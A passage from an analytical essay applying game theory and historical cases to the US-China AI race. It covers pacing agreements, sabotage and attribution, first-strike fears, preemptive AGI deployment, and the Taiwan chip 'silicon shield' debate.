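Rivals can find an AI developer's buildings more easily than they can learn what it has achieved. Satellite images and permits show roughly how much power a data centre uses, but not what its chips are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model, or run thousands of copies of an old one on AI research. A better training method can double a site's output without changing how the site looks from above.

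Released models show a rival's progress late, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap between published American and Chinese models was seven months. If American developers hold their models back for four months and Chinese developers for one, the real gap would be ten months. Outsiders don't know the delays, which change whenever a company decides to hold a model back.

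Secrecy can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An AI company's silence is harder to interpret, because the company may only be hiding its methods from commercial competitors.

Hidden progress also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to pace themselves so that safety research could catch up, and several rival executives voiced support. Later that month Fudenberg and Koh modelled when two self-interested firms would slow down without government intervention (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026).

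Each firm chooses its speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed within that range. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research. If either is caught going faster, the other starts racing too.

The economists then add a lag before each firm can see what the other has built. A firm that cheats can race unseen for the whole lag, and it keeps the lead it gains. If a firm working safely advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the cheat gains a lead equal to three months' work at full speed before its rival reacts.

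Fudenberg and Koh find that the effect of the lag depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race even if the lag is tiny. When it is high enough, fear of disaster keeps them pacing however long the lag is. At intermediate levels of risk, they keep pacing only if the lag is short.

The tolerable lag is very sensitive to the risk in that middle range. With the growth and discount rates from one of their examples, and a constant risk whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, pacing is impossible if disasters arrive at a rate below 0.5 per unit of time, and it survives any lag if the rate is 1 or higher. At a rate of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is the time a racing firm would need to raise its profit by about a fifth against a rival that stood still, and at 0.8 it is the time the firm would need to double its profit. If two developers came to think AI somewhat less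 dangerous, an arrangement that had survived a fair amount of secrecy could collapse.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), complicates the case for openness. In the model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. But faster news can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may prefer to keep going until it sees the other stop. This problem disappears once detection is fast enough.

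Both models concern firms, though the economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Neither model includes sabotage, so a firm that cheats risks only more competition from its rival. Cheating would be less attractive if the rival could also wreck the cheat's data centre. But the rival might then attack on suspicion alone, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory, and hit a developer that had kept its word. Agreed verification would shorten the lag. It is a separate question whether threats of sabotage can deter anyone when visibility is this poor.

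### Attack or accident?

A victim may not know it has been attacked, because big, complicated machines often fail on their own. If sabotage has a 2% chance of halting work at a data centre in a given month and ordinary faults have a 10% chance, a stoppage is about five times as likely to be a fault as sabotage. During a crisis, the owner might raise its estimate of the chance of sabotage to 10%. The same evidence would then make sabotage and a fault look equally likely.

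Countries can mistake sabotage for an accident, or an accident for sabotage. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Iranian engineers had blamed bad parts, faulty engineering or incompetence for centrifuge failures that the Stuxnet worm was causing. In February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and by the end of April the United States was at war with Spain. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the cause was probably a fire in one of the ship's coal bunkers.

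Doubt about whether sabotage took place, or who was responsible, makes retaliation less likely and sabotage less risky. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models this problem with several potential attackers and one defender. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party, but has imperfect evidence of whether an attack occurred and who carried it out.

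"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" finds that deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, or if it detects more attacks without becoming worse at identifying the attacker. But seeking more certainty about the culprit can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates when it is at least 60% sure who attacked, and its evidence always leaves it 70% sure, so it always retaliates. Better forensic work might leave it 95% sure in half of all cases and 45% sure in the rest, when it would not retaliate. It would punish fewer innocent states, but a guilty one would escape about a third of the time.

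If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others can then attack at lower risk, so they become more aggressive too. For example, if a large American data centre failed during a race, China would be an obvious suspect. That would make an attack safer for any third state that wanted to slow the Americans down or would be glad to see the two leaders fight.

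## Standoffs in which either side can strike first

Two states can both prefer peace and still attack each other, because each fears that the other is about to strike. Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines how each side's fear can increase the other's. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him, but either has a reason to shoot if he thinks the other will.

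Schelling wanted to know whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, even between rational players who understood the danger. It can if neither government knows exactly how nervous the other is. Suppose that 10% of the governments a state might be facing would attack regardless of what they expected it to do, and that each percentage point in the perceived chance of being attacked would lead another 0.8% to attack. Once each side allows for the other's fear, the chance of attack rises from 10% to 18%, then to 24.4%, and eventually to 50%. If each point led only another 0.5% to attack, the chance would level off at 20%. In the first case, four fifths of the final chance of attack comes from governments that would not attack if they felt safe.

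### How much fear is enough

If neither side strikes, each gets a payoff of *a*. If both strike, each gets *d*. If only one strikes, it gets *b* and the other gets *e*.

Suppose a is greater than b, so peace is better than a successful surprise attack, and d is greater than e, so a side that expects an attack would rather fight back at once than take the blow. If x is the chance that the rival will strike, waiting is worth (1 − x)a + xe and striking is worth (1 − x)b + xd. Striking is better once

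**x > (a − b) / ((a − b) + (d − e))**

With payoffs of 10, 8, 2 and 0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. If waiting while the rival strikes is worth −6 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. It falls because trusting the rival has become more dangerous, even though the rival is no more aggressive and has no more to gain from attacking.

With these payoffs, the standoff is a stag hunt, which has two stable outcomes. If each side expects the other to wait, both wait and get 10 each. If each expects the other to attack, both strike and get 2 each, and neither has made a mistake given what it expected.

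| Situation | a | b | d | e | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (stag hunt) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Strike if an attack is more than 50% likely |
| Taking the blow is disastrous (stag hunt) | 10 | 8 | 2 | −6 | Strike if an attack is more than 20% likely |
| Striking first beats peace (prisoner's dilemma) | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 | Always strike |
| Striking first beats peace, but both striking is worst (chicken) | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0 | Strike if an attack is less than 50% likely |
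| Peace beats striking first, and both striking is worst | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0 | Never strike |

Fear has opposite effects in the stag hunt and in chicken. A government in a stag hunt attacks because it expects an attack, so threatening it is dangerous and reassuring it helps. In chicken, a government attacks because it expects the other side to hold back, so a believable threat restrains it. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither threats nor reassurance about the rival's next move makes any difference, because a government is tempted to strike whatever it expects the rival to do.

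Two rivals can play different games at different stages. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Building is a prisoner's dilemma if each state loses 1 by building but can take 2 from the other if it builds alone. Using the weapons is more like a stag hunt, because each side prefers peace to a war that it starts. A race for AI might likewise be a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to work and a stag hunt over whether to attack.

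### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explains how states that only want to keep what they have can come to look threatening. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, which he calls the security dilemma. Britain, for instance, needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw a threat of invasion.

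In a technology race, a state that wants early warning of a rival's breakthrough may try to place agents inside the rival's laboratories or gain access to its networks. The rival cannot easily tell whether the intruders came to watch or to prepare an attack.

Jervis thinks the security dilemma is driven mostly by how much a player loses by cooperating with someone who doesn't cooperate back, which is e in the table. A starving hunter may leave the stag hunt to chase a rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions, because he will die if he is wrong about them. States are usually harder to kill than people. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. In effect, it moves second rather than at the same time.

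Americans disagreed about e when they debated whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

A state that becomes hard to hurt by growing much stronger than everyone else gives its neighbours more to fear, because it can attack them without suffering much in return. Jervis prefers a situation in which a state loses little if another cheats but a lot if cooperation breaks down for good. An AI developer might come close to this by keeping backup copies of model weights and spare computing capacity, which limit the damage from one attack without making a long conflict attractive.

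Jervis also asks whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he splits into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defence, which mainly affects how much both sides spend. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack, which determines how dangerous a crisis is. If striking first is better, neither side can safely wait for clear evidence, and each treats ambiguous evidence as a sign of hostility.

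Governments may misjudge whether striking first gives an advantage. A mistaken belief that it does caused harm in Europe before the First World War. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century had persuaded European leaders that the attacker had the advantage. They expected the next war to be short too, so they found allies in advance and responded sharply to each other's military spending. When the war came, defenders turned out to be so strong that Britain and France struggled for years to push the Germans out of France.

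A government can also forget to consider peace, the outcome in which neither side moves. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. It concluded that Britain should build. An official who leaves out that possibility compares only outcomes in which at least one side has moved, and moving first will nearly always look best.

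Jervis accepts that reassurance is sometimes unwise. British leaders in the 1930s were so anxious not to repeat the mistakes that led to the First World War that they treated Hitler as someone with limited grievances.

### Weapons that are also targets

Schelling's problem arises when a strike protects the attacker from being struck. In June 1967, Egypt's bombers could threaten Israel once airborne but were nearly helpless on their airfields, so whoever attacked first could remove most of the threat. Wrecking a data centre, by contrast, may slow a rival's AI programme without damaging the intelligence service or air force that would carry out the rival's own attack.

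This changes the sabotage condition. For two equal rivals with the numbers from the first example, winning is worth 100, and an attack raises the attacker's chance of winning by 15 percentage points but lowers its payoff by 12. Losing is again worth 40, or 5 if the winner shuts the loser out. If the attacks are independent, two of them cancel out and leave each side 12 worse off. If a strike disarms the rival and both sides plan to attack, only the first strike takes place, and each side has an even chance of making it.

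| Losing is worth | Does a strike disarm? | Both wait | Strike alone | Both plan to strike | Wait while the rival strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | 70 | 67 | 58 | 61 |
| 40 | Yes | 70 | 67 | 64 | 61 |
| 5 | No | 52.5 | 54.75 | 40.5 | 38.25 |
| 5 | Yes | 52.5 | 54.75 | 46.5 | 38.25 |

If losing the race is bearable and a strike would not disarm the other side, neither side attacks, however frightened it is, because expecting sabotage does not make committing it more useful. If a strike would disarm the other side, the rivals are in a stag hunt, and each attacks once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If losing means being shut out, they are in a prisoner's dilemma whether or not a strike disarms, and each is tempted to attack even without fear of a first strike.

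Reciprocal fear is probably a smaller part of the danger in the AI race than one would expect from the nuclear comparison, at least for now, because most of the people and equipment a state would use to attack a rival's data centre are outside its own data centres. This would change if AI systems planned and carried out a state's cyber operations, since the data centres running them would then be both weapons and targets. It could also change if one side expected sabotage to lead to a wider war in which striking first was an advantage.

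The nuclear powers dealt with the problem by making their weapons hard to destroy. In the 1950s many people believed that two states with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, argued that they would not if one could destroy the other's bombers on the ground. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* also argued for forces that could survive an attack, partly because they would reduce the risk of a war started by a false alarm or by a third party's deliberate mischief. When both sides have such forces, striking first does little to protect the attacker, and a government that sees an alarming radar signal can take the time to check it.

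In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes something comparable for AI. He worries about what the United States or China would do if it thought the other was close to superintelligence, and he recommends restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience raises e, and assurance lowers x.

### Two models from RAND

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, the American think tank where Schelling wrote his paper, also model the AI race as a game in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose K, which represents dangers such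 as loss of control over the AI, its use to create weapons, or a conflict between great powers.

Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances. If a country accelerates alone, its chance of being first rises by h. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

**h(A − B) > K**

Suppose accelerating alone adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, being first is worth 100 and the shared loss is 15. If coming second is worth 5, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 95 = 19, which is more than 15, so both countries accelerate. If coming second is worth 40, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is less than 15, so each country is willing to stick to the baseline if the other does.

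Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium in the second case, however large the shared cost K is. Once one country accelerates, both will suffer K, so the other might as well improve its chances. The size of K determines how much the countries must trust each other to hold back. With a shared cost of 15, each accelerates if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will. With a shared cost of 60, that threshold rises to 80%. In this model, greater danger therefore makes restraint more stable, provided both countries see the danger.

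Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose a country earns 3 per round if both keep to the baseline, 2 if both accelerate and 4 if it accelerates alone. Coming second is again worth 5 and the shared loss is 15, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country promises to keep to the baseline until the other breaks the agreement, and then to accelerate in every later round.

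This threat can sustain the agreement if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, but not if it has a 90% chance. When arrival is that likely, a country that cheats will probably win or lose before the other can respond. The model keeps the chance of arrival constant, so it does not show what happens as AGI gets closer. If both countries could foresee a round in which cheating would pay off, each would have a reason to cheat in the round before. The same reasoning could then apply to each earlier round, and the agreement could collapse.

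Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on both countries seeing the same payoffs and risks. They also mention that coming second could be an advantage if the second country can learn from the first. In that case, neither would have a reason to rush.

Their model does not include sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, adds it to a race between the United States and China. In its single-round game, the two countries would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The high-stakes rows in the table above have the same structure.

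Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result on repetition is surprising because repeated play is the standard way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and can work in Abraham and colleagues' analysis. One possible explanation is that damage carries over, leaving the victim of sabotage in one round less able to punish the saboteur in the next.

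The last version of Root's model includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. These could give the two countries reason to cooperate on keeping AGI from spreading. Both RAND models therefore suggest that a shared danger can support restraint.

### When to strike

The games above treat an attack as a choice made at one moment. In a long race, an attacker can also wait for a better opportunity, at the risk that its rival will act first. Mathematicians study this trade-off through duels, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines as games in which two opponents with limited ammunition choose when to fire. *Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019) gives the example of companies deciding when to advertise or offer a discount.

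In the simplest duel, the players walk towards each other with one bullet each. A shot fired at time t hits with probability t, which rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In the usual scoring, as Tadashi Kurisu describes it, a player scores 1 for hitting the other first, −1 for being hit first, and 0 if both survive or they hit each other at the same moment.

If both guns are noisy, each player knows when the other has fired. A player who fires and misses loses, because the opponent can then walk up and shoot at point-blank range. Firing at time t is therefore worth t − (1 − t), or 2t − 1, and letting the opponent fire at time t is worth 1 − 2t. At t = 0.4, firing is worth −0.2 and letting the opponent fire is worth 0.2, so it is better to wait. At t = 0.6 the values are reversed, so it is better to fire. Both players fire at t = 1/2, where the two values are equal.

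More generally, the best time to fire in a noisy duel is when the two players' chances of a hit add up to 1. If the worse shot's chance is always the square of the better shot's, they fire when the better shot has about a 62% chance and the worse shot about 38%. If one side's attack becomes less likely to succeed, the other has less to fear from waiting, so both fire later.

Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, describes his search for the solution to the silent version, in which neither player can tell whether the other has fired and missed. Always firing when the chance of hitting reaches 1/2 no longer works. An opponent could fire at 0.49, and if he missed, the other player would not know it was safe to wait and would still fire at 1/2. The opponent would gain 0.235 on average.

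A player in a silent duel therefore has to be unpredictable. The best strategy is to choose a random time after t = 1/3, with a probability density of

**1/(4t³)**

Earlier times are thus more likely than later ones. The opponent cannot exploit this pattern, because firing at any time from 1/3 onwards is worth 0 to them. Firing at 0.2 would be worth −0.2, because the shot would probably miss.

Half of all shots in the silent duel come before about t = 0.45, and 62.5% come before 1/2. This suggests that covert attacks will usually come earlier than open ones. But a few shots come very late, so the average time is still exactly 1/2. Secrecy mainly makes the timing hard to predict, so a rival would be wrong to feel safe just because the best moment for an attack seems some way off.

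An open attack on a data centre resembles a noisy shot, because everyone would know if it failed and the attacker would have lost the advantage of surprise. A covert attempt that fails without the target noticing resembles a silent shot. Either kind of attack might become more accurate as the attacker learns more about the site.

The comparison with a duel is imperfect because the payoffs in a duel add up to zero. One side's loss is the other's gain, so the two sides cannot both gain from peace, and a war that ruined both would count the same as no war. *Games of Timing* (Garnaev, 2000) considers a silent duel whose payoffs need not add up to zero. Including the damage from retaliation in the payoffs could remove any reason to fire.

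States can also try more than once. Kun (2022) wrote a program for silent duels with several actions, in which each action has its own time range and probabilities. One side may also not know that the duel has started. *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* solves a case where one player can see the other from the start but does not know when the other has spotted him. A laggard whose spies have found a secret project is in a similar position.

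An attack becomes less likely to succeed each month if the leader is adding guards, backup sites and better computer security faster than the laggard is learning how to attack. The laggard then has no reason to wait for better odds, and an announcement that the leader will soon protect its data centres could prompt it to attack sooner.

### Deploying first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan (2026), models rivals who can move first by deploying AGI rather than by attacking each other. The longer they spend on safety research before deploying, the safer the AGI becomes. As in a duel, waiting improves the chance of success but gives the rival an opportunity to move, though here a failure harms both sides.

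V is the value of a successful AGI, I is the investment it takes, D is the damage from a catastrophe and π is the chance that the AGI works as intended. In the simplest case, the winner takes all the value. The side that deploys first expects a payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other side expects −(1 − π)D, because it gets none of the value but suffers the same damage if there is a catastrophe.

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy and a state that waits stays at peace, with a payoff of 0. There, a first strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than

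**(I + (1 − π)D) / π**

| Chance of success (π) | Damage (D) | V needed for a nuclear first strike | V needed to deploy AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 910 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,010 | 10 |

*Investment (I) is 1 throughout.*

Greater damage makes a nuclear first strike less attractive but does not discourage a side from deploying AGI. This creates what Tan calls a "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects a negative payoff. If V is 50, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the first to deploy expects −26 and the other expects −50, so both want to be first. The region grows as D rises.

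The problem gets worse if each side thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a developer gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance. With D at 100, deploying first has an extra benefit of 10 because it avoids the rival's riskier AGI. The developer would deploy even if AGI had no other value to it, and a larger D would then speed up the race. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would frighten both sides into slowing down, unless it also led them to change the payoffs.

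One such change would be to share the prize. With I at 1, D at 100 and π at 0.5, the loser would have to receive 49.5% of it before the two sides waited as long as would be best for them jointly. The commitment problem would make such a nearly equal split hard to promise. Another option is to make developers put up money that they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty must equal 2D to account for the harm to both sides. By his own definition of the suicide region, a penalty of D would already close it, but either sum is impossibly large if D is the cost of a global catastrophe.

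Tan's result depends heavily on what happens if a side waits. Waiting preserves the peace in his nuclear case, but in his AGI case the rival deploys. Two AGI developers could both wait, however, and each would then get 0, which is better than −26, so the example becomes a stag hunt. If both rush and each has an even chance of being first, they expect −38, so a side should deploy only if it thinks there is more than about a 68% chance that its rival will. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal when the rival's choice is in doubt, since setting D at 1,000 raises this threshold to about 98%.

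Tan anticipates part of this objection, saying that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing and each assumes the other is accelerating. But a rival can be accelerating without being about to deploy a system that it expects would leave it worse off. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed a rival to be far from AGI, the leader could again weigh the full harm of a catastrophe. He expects trouble near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees the leader about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

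He also assumes that the loser cannot retaliate, because a working AGI would give the winner total dominance. In Kreps and colleagues, the contributors disagree about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all, and Fearon's argument about hidden submarines and mobile launchers applies here. If there is a 10% chance that the loser could inflict damage of 100 on the winner, the value needed to deploy, at π = 0.5, rises from 2 to 12. If the damage is 1,000, it rises to 102. When the loser may be able to retaliate, the scale of destruction therefore deters again, as it does in the nuclear case.

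This holds only if retaliation hurts the loser less than the winner. If a war would hurt both equally, the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels, just as D does. Mutual destruction can still deter, but only if each side is convinced that the other will not move, so that waiting is safe.

Tan's players also cannot sabotage each other. Suppose a side is sure that its rival is about to deploy, and can launch an attack that lowers its own payoff by 12 and has a 50% chance of ensuring that nobody deploys. With V at 50, π at 0.5 and D at 100, its expected payoff is −37 from attacking and −26 from deploying first, so it deploys. With D at 1,000, the payoffs are −262 and −476, so it attacks. A government that took the risk of catastrophe seriously enough would therefore try to stop its rival from deploying rather than deploy first.

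## Standoffs over a bottleneck both sides need

When two rivals depend on the same chip factory, wrecking it delays both their programmes. An attack helps the laggard only if the loss hurts the leader more, or if the laggard can replace the factory sooner.

Suppose the leader needs 24 months to finish and the laggard needs 30. Without the factory, the leader would need 48 months and the laggard 42, perhaps because the laggard has more practice working with poorer chips. Destroying the factory delays the leader by 24 months and the laggard by only 12. The leader's extra 12 months of delay are more than its 6-month lead, so the laggard ends up 6 months ahead.

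If the laggard would need 60 months without the factory, it would end up 12 months behind. It would gain only a delay, because the leader would finish in 48 months instead of 24. That might still appeal to a laggard that expects to be shut out, because the rival's government could change or the two sides could reach an agreement in the extra two years.

| Months to finish | Leader | Laggard | Result |
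|---|---|---|---|
| Factory running | 24 | 30 | Leader ahead by 6 |
| No factory, laggard copes well | 48 | 42 | Laggard ahead by 6 |
| No factory, laggard copes badly | 48 | 60 | Leader ahead by 12 |
| No factory, laggard copes well, leader has a stockpile | 36 | 42 | Leader ahead by 6 |
| No factory, laggard copes badly but has a stockpile | 48 | 45 | Laggard ahead by 3 |

The laggard has less reason to attack if the leader has a stockpile of chips, and more reason if it has one itself. This creates another security dilemma, because a laggard that stockpiles chips as a precaution can appear to be preparing an attack.

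If luck matters as much as in the theft example, where an 8-month lead gave the leader an 84% chance of winning, a 6-month lead gives it about 77%. Destroying the factory cuts that to 23% if the laggard copes well, but raises it to about 93% if the laggard copes badly. In the first case, a laggard that values winning 95 more than losing would gain about 52 from an attack that was sure to work. But it would also lose much more than the 12 assumed for sabotaging a rival's data centre, because its own economy would go without everything else the factory supplied, and it would probably face a war with the country where the factory stands.

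### A dispute over access

Two rivals can also lose a factory that neither wants to destroy. Suppose they quarrel over its output, and each can yield or hold out. If both yield, they share the output and get 3 each. If only one holds out, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both hold out, the quarrel ends in a blockade or a war that ruins the factory, and both get 0.

This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield. It has three equilibria. In two of them one side yields and the other holds out, and each rival prefers the one in which the other yields. In the third, both choose at random. If the rival holds out with probability h, holding out is worth 4(1 − h) and yielding is worth 2h + 3(1 − h), or 3 − h. The two are equal when h is 1/3. Each side then holds out a third of the time, so both hold out and lose the factory with probability 1/9. Each expects about 2.67,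 which is less than the 3 it would get if both yielded.

Stockpiles and substitutes reduce the harm from losing the factory. The table shows the effect of raising the payoff from that loss above 0, using the unpredictable equilibrium wherever there is one.

| Payoff from losing the factory (side A, side B) | A holds out | B holds out | Chance of losing the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
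| 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2.5, 0 | Always | Never | 0 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | Always | Always | 1 |

In the second row, A has the stockpile, yet B becomes more likely to hold out. In this kind of equilibrium, each side's behaviour has to keep the other indifferent between holding out and giving way, and a side with a stockpile is indifferent only if its rival is more likely to hold out. Real governments may not behave this way, so the last two rows are a better guide. A side that still gets 2.5 if the factory is lost does better by holding out, whatever its rival does. If only one side is this well protected, it wins the dispute and the factory survives. If both are, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which they ruin the factory and get 2.5 each, instead of the 3 each they would have got by sharing it.

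A public commitment can have the same effect as a big stockpile. Suppose a president has promised voters never to yield and would lose 3 by breaking the promise. Yielding is now worth at most 0, so the president holds out and the rival does best to give way. This works only if the rival hears the promise before making one of its own, because if both presidents have promised, neither will yield and they lose the factory.

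Nobody seems to have published a formal model of an AI bottleneck that two rivals share, so applying these examples to AI is reasoning by analogy. The closest may be the general trade model in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026). In it, a country tries to coerce another only if it expects a concession, and it expects none if the target would lose no more from a breakdown than the coercer would. A country with a strong norm against giving in to coercion also needs a smaller secure supply.

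Role-playing games offer some weak evidence about how such disputes might go. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. States often began to negotiate only near the end of the race, and under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. When they did sign a hurried agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyber or military conflict. The game's designers ran the sessions and decided what each move achieved, so the results partly reflect their expectations.

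### The silicon shield

The most important shared bottleneck in AI is chip production in Taiwan. The island makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, and nearly all of those come from TSMC. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Some people believe that Taiwan's chip factories act as a "silicon shield", protecting the island because an attacker would lose the chips too. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in an American television interview that somebody whose priority was economic well-being might refrain from attacking, and that a war would destroy everything (Taipei Times, 2022).

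Chang's condition matters because Chinese leaders may care more about unification than about chips. The shield also depends on China being able to buy the chips in peacetime. Hsu (2022) described China's dependence on Taiwanese chips as a form of deterrence, and warned that Washington might push TSMC to cut off most of its business in China. TVBS News reported that in April 2025 a board member of TSMC's education foundation urged the public not to treat chips as a permanent guarantee of security.

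### The "Broken Nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by making its aftermath unbearable for China, so that the factories would be a liability rather than a prize. They proposed this because they thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to invade successfully within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

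Under the proposal, Taiwan would threaten to make TSMC's factories unusable if China invaded. Chinese factories had made only 6% of the chips that China used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected the loss of TSMC to paralyse China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. They did not think this threat would be enough by itself, so they added sanctions, preparations for Taiwanese resistance, and a warning that American allies might build nuclear weapons. They also wanted to make peace more tolerable for Beijing by having Washington state clearly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

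China would have good reason to doubt the threat. By the time Taiwan had to carry it out, deterrence would have failed, and Taiwan would be wrecking its most valuable industry only for revenge. McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that a confirmed invasion would trigger automatically, along with public plans to give Taiwan's chip engineers refuge abroad. In the dispute over access, this amounts to a promise the president cannot break.

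Sweden made a similar threat about its iron mines in the Second World War to deter a German invasion. But Sweden was also selling Germany the ore, so Germany already had a reason not to risk losing it by invading, and the threat added to that reason. The threat would have been a much weaker deterrent if Sweden had already cut Germany off.

### Objections from Taiwan and from analysts

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's factories. In October 2022 the island's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators that this was unnecessary because China could not produce advanced chips even if it captured the factories, according to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*. TSMC needs foreign equipment such as ASML's lithography machines to make those chips, so other countries could stop its production.

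Chip factories depend on many inputs, which supports his argument. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD findings that making chips can take more than a thousand steps and that some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Japanese companies are major suppliers of silicon wafers and the light-sensitive coatings applied to them. A threat to cut off supplies is also more credible than a threat to demolish the factories, because the governments imposing the cut-off would not be destroying their own property and could reverse it later.

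The argument resumed in May 2023, when the American congressman Seth Moulton told a conference that the United States could threaten to "blow up TSMC". He gave this as an example of ideas under discussion and did not call it the best strategy. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, replied that losing TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. According to Taiwan News, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities.

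A clip of Moulton's remark spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A legislator from Taiwan's ruling party told FTV News that this was a campaign of "cognitive warfare", while one from the opposition asked why anybody would destroy TSMC in a conflict. The threat does harm even in peacetime, because it gives people in Taiwan reason to think that their protector might bomb them.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, so destroying the factories during a war would weaken its defence. The article favours a plain embargo on chips to China instead. But Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump nominated for a senior Pentagon post in late 2024, has repeatedly argued for destroying the plants if China invades, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks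 Amid US-China Conflict*.

Chen's answer and the "Broken Nest" proposal both assume that China would want the factories for itself. China might instead want to deprive the United States of their output. In that case, neither a foreign cut-off nor demolition would deter an invasion, because either one would achieve China's aim.

### When only one side can buy the chips

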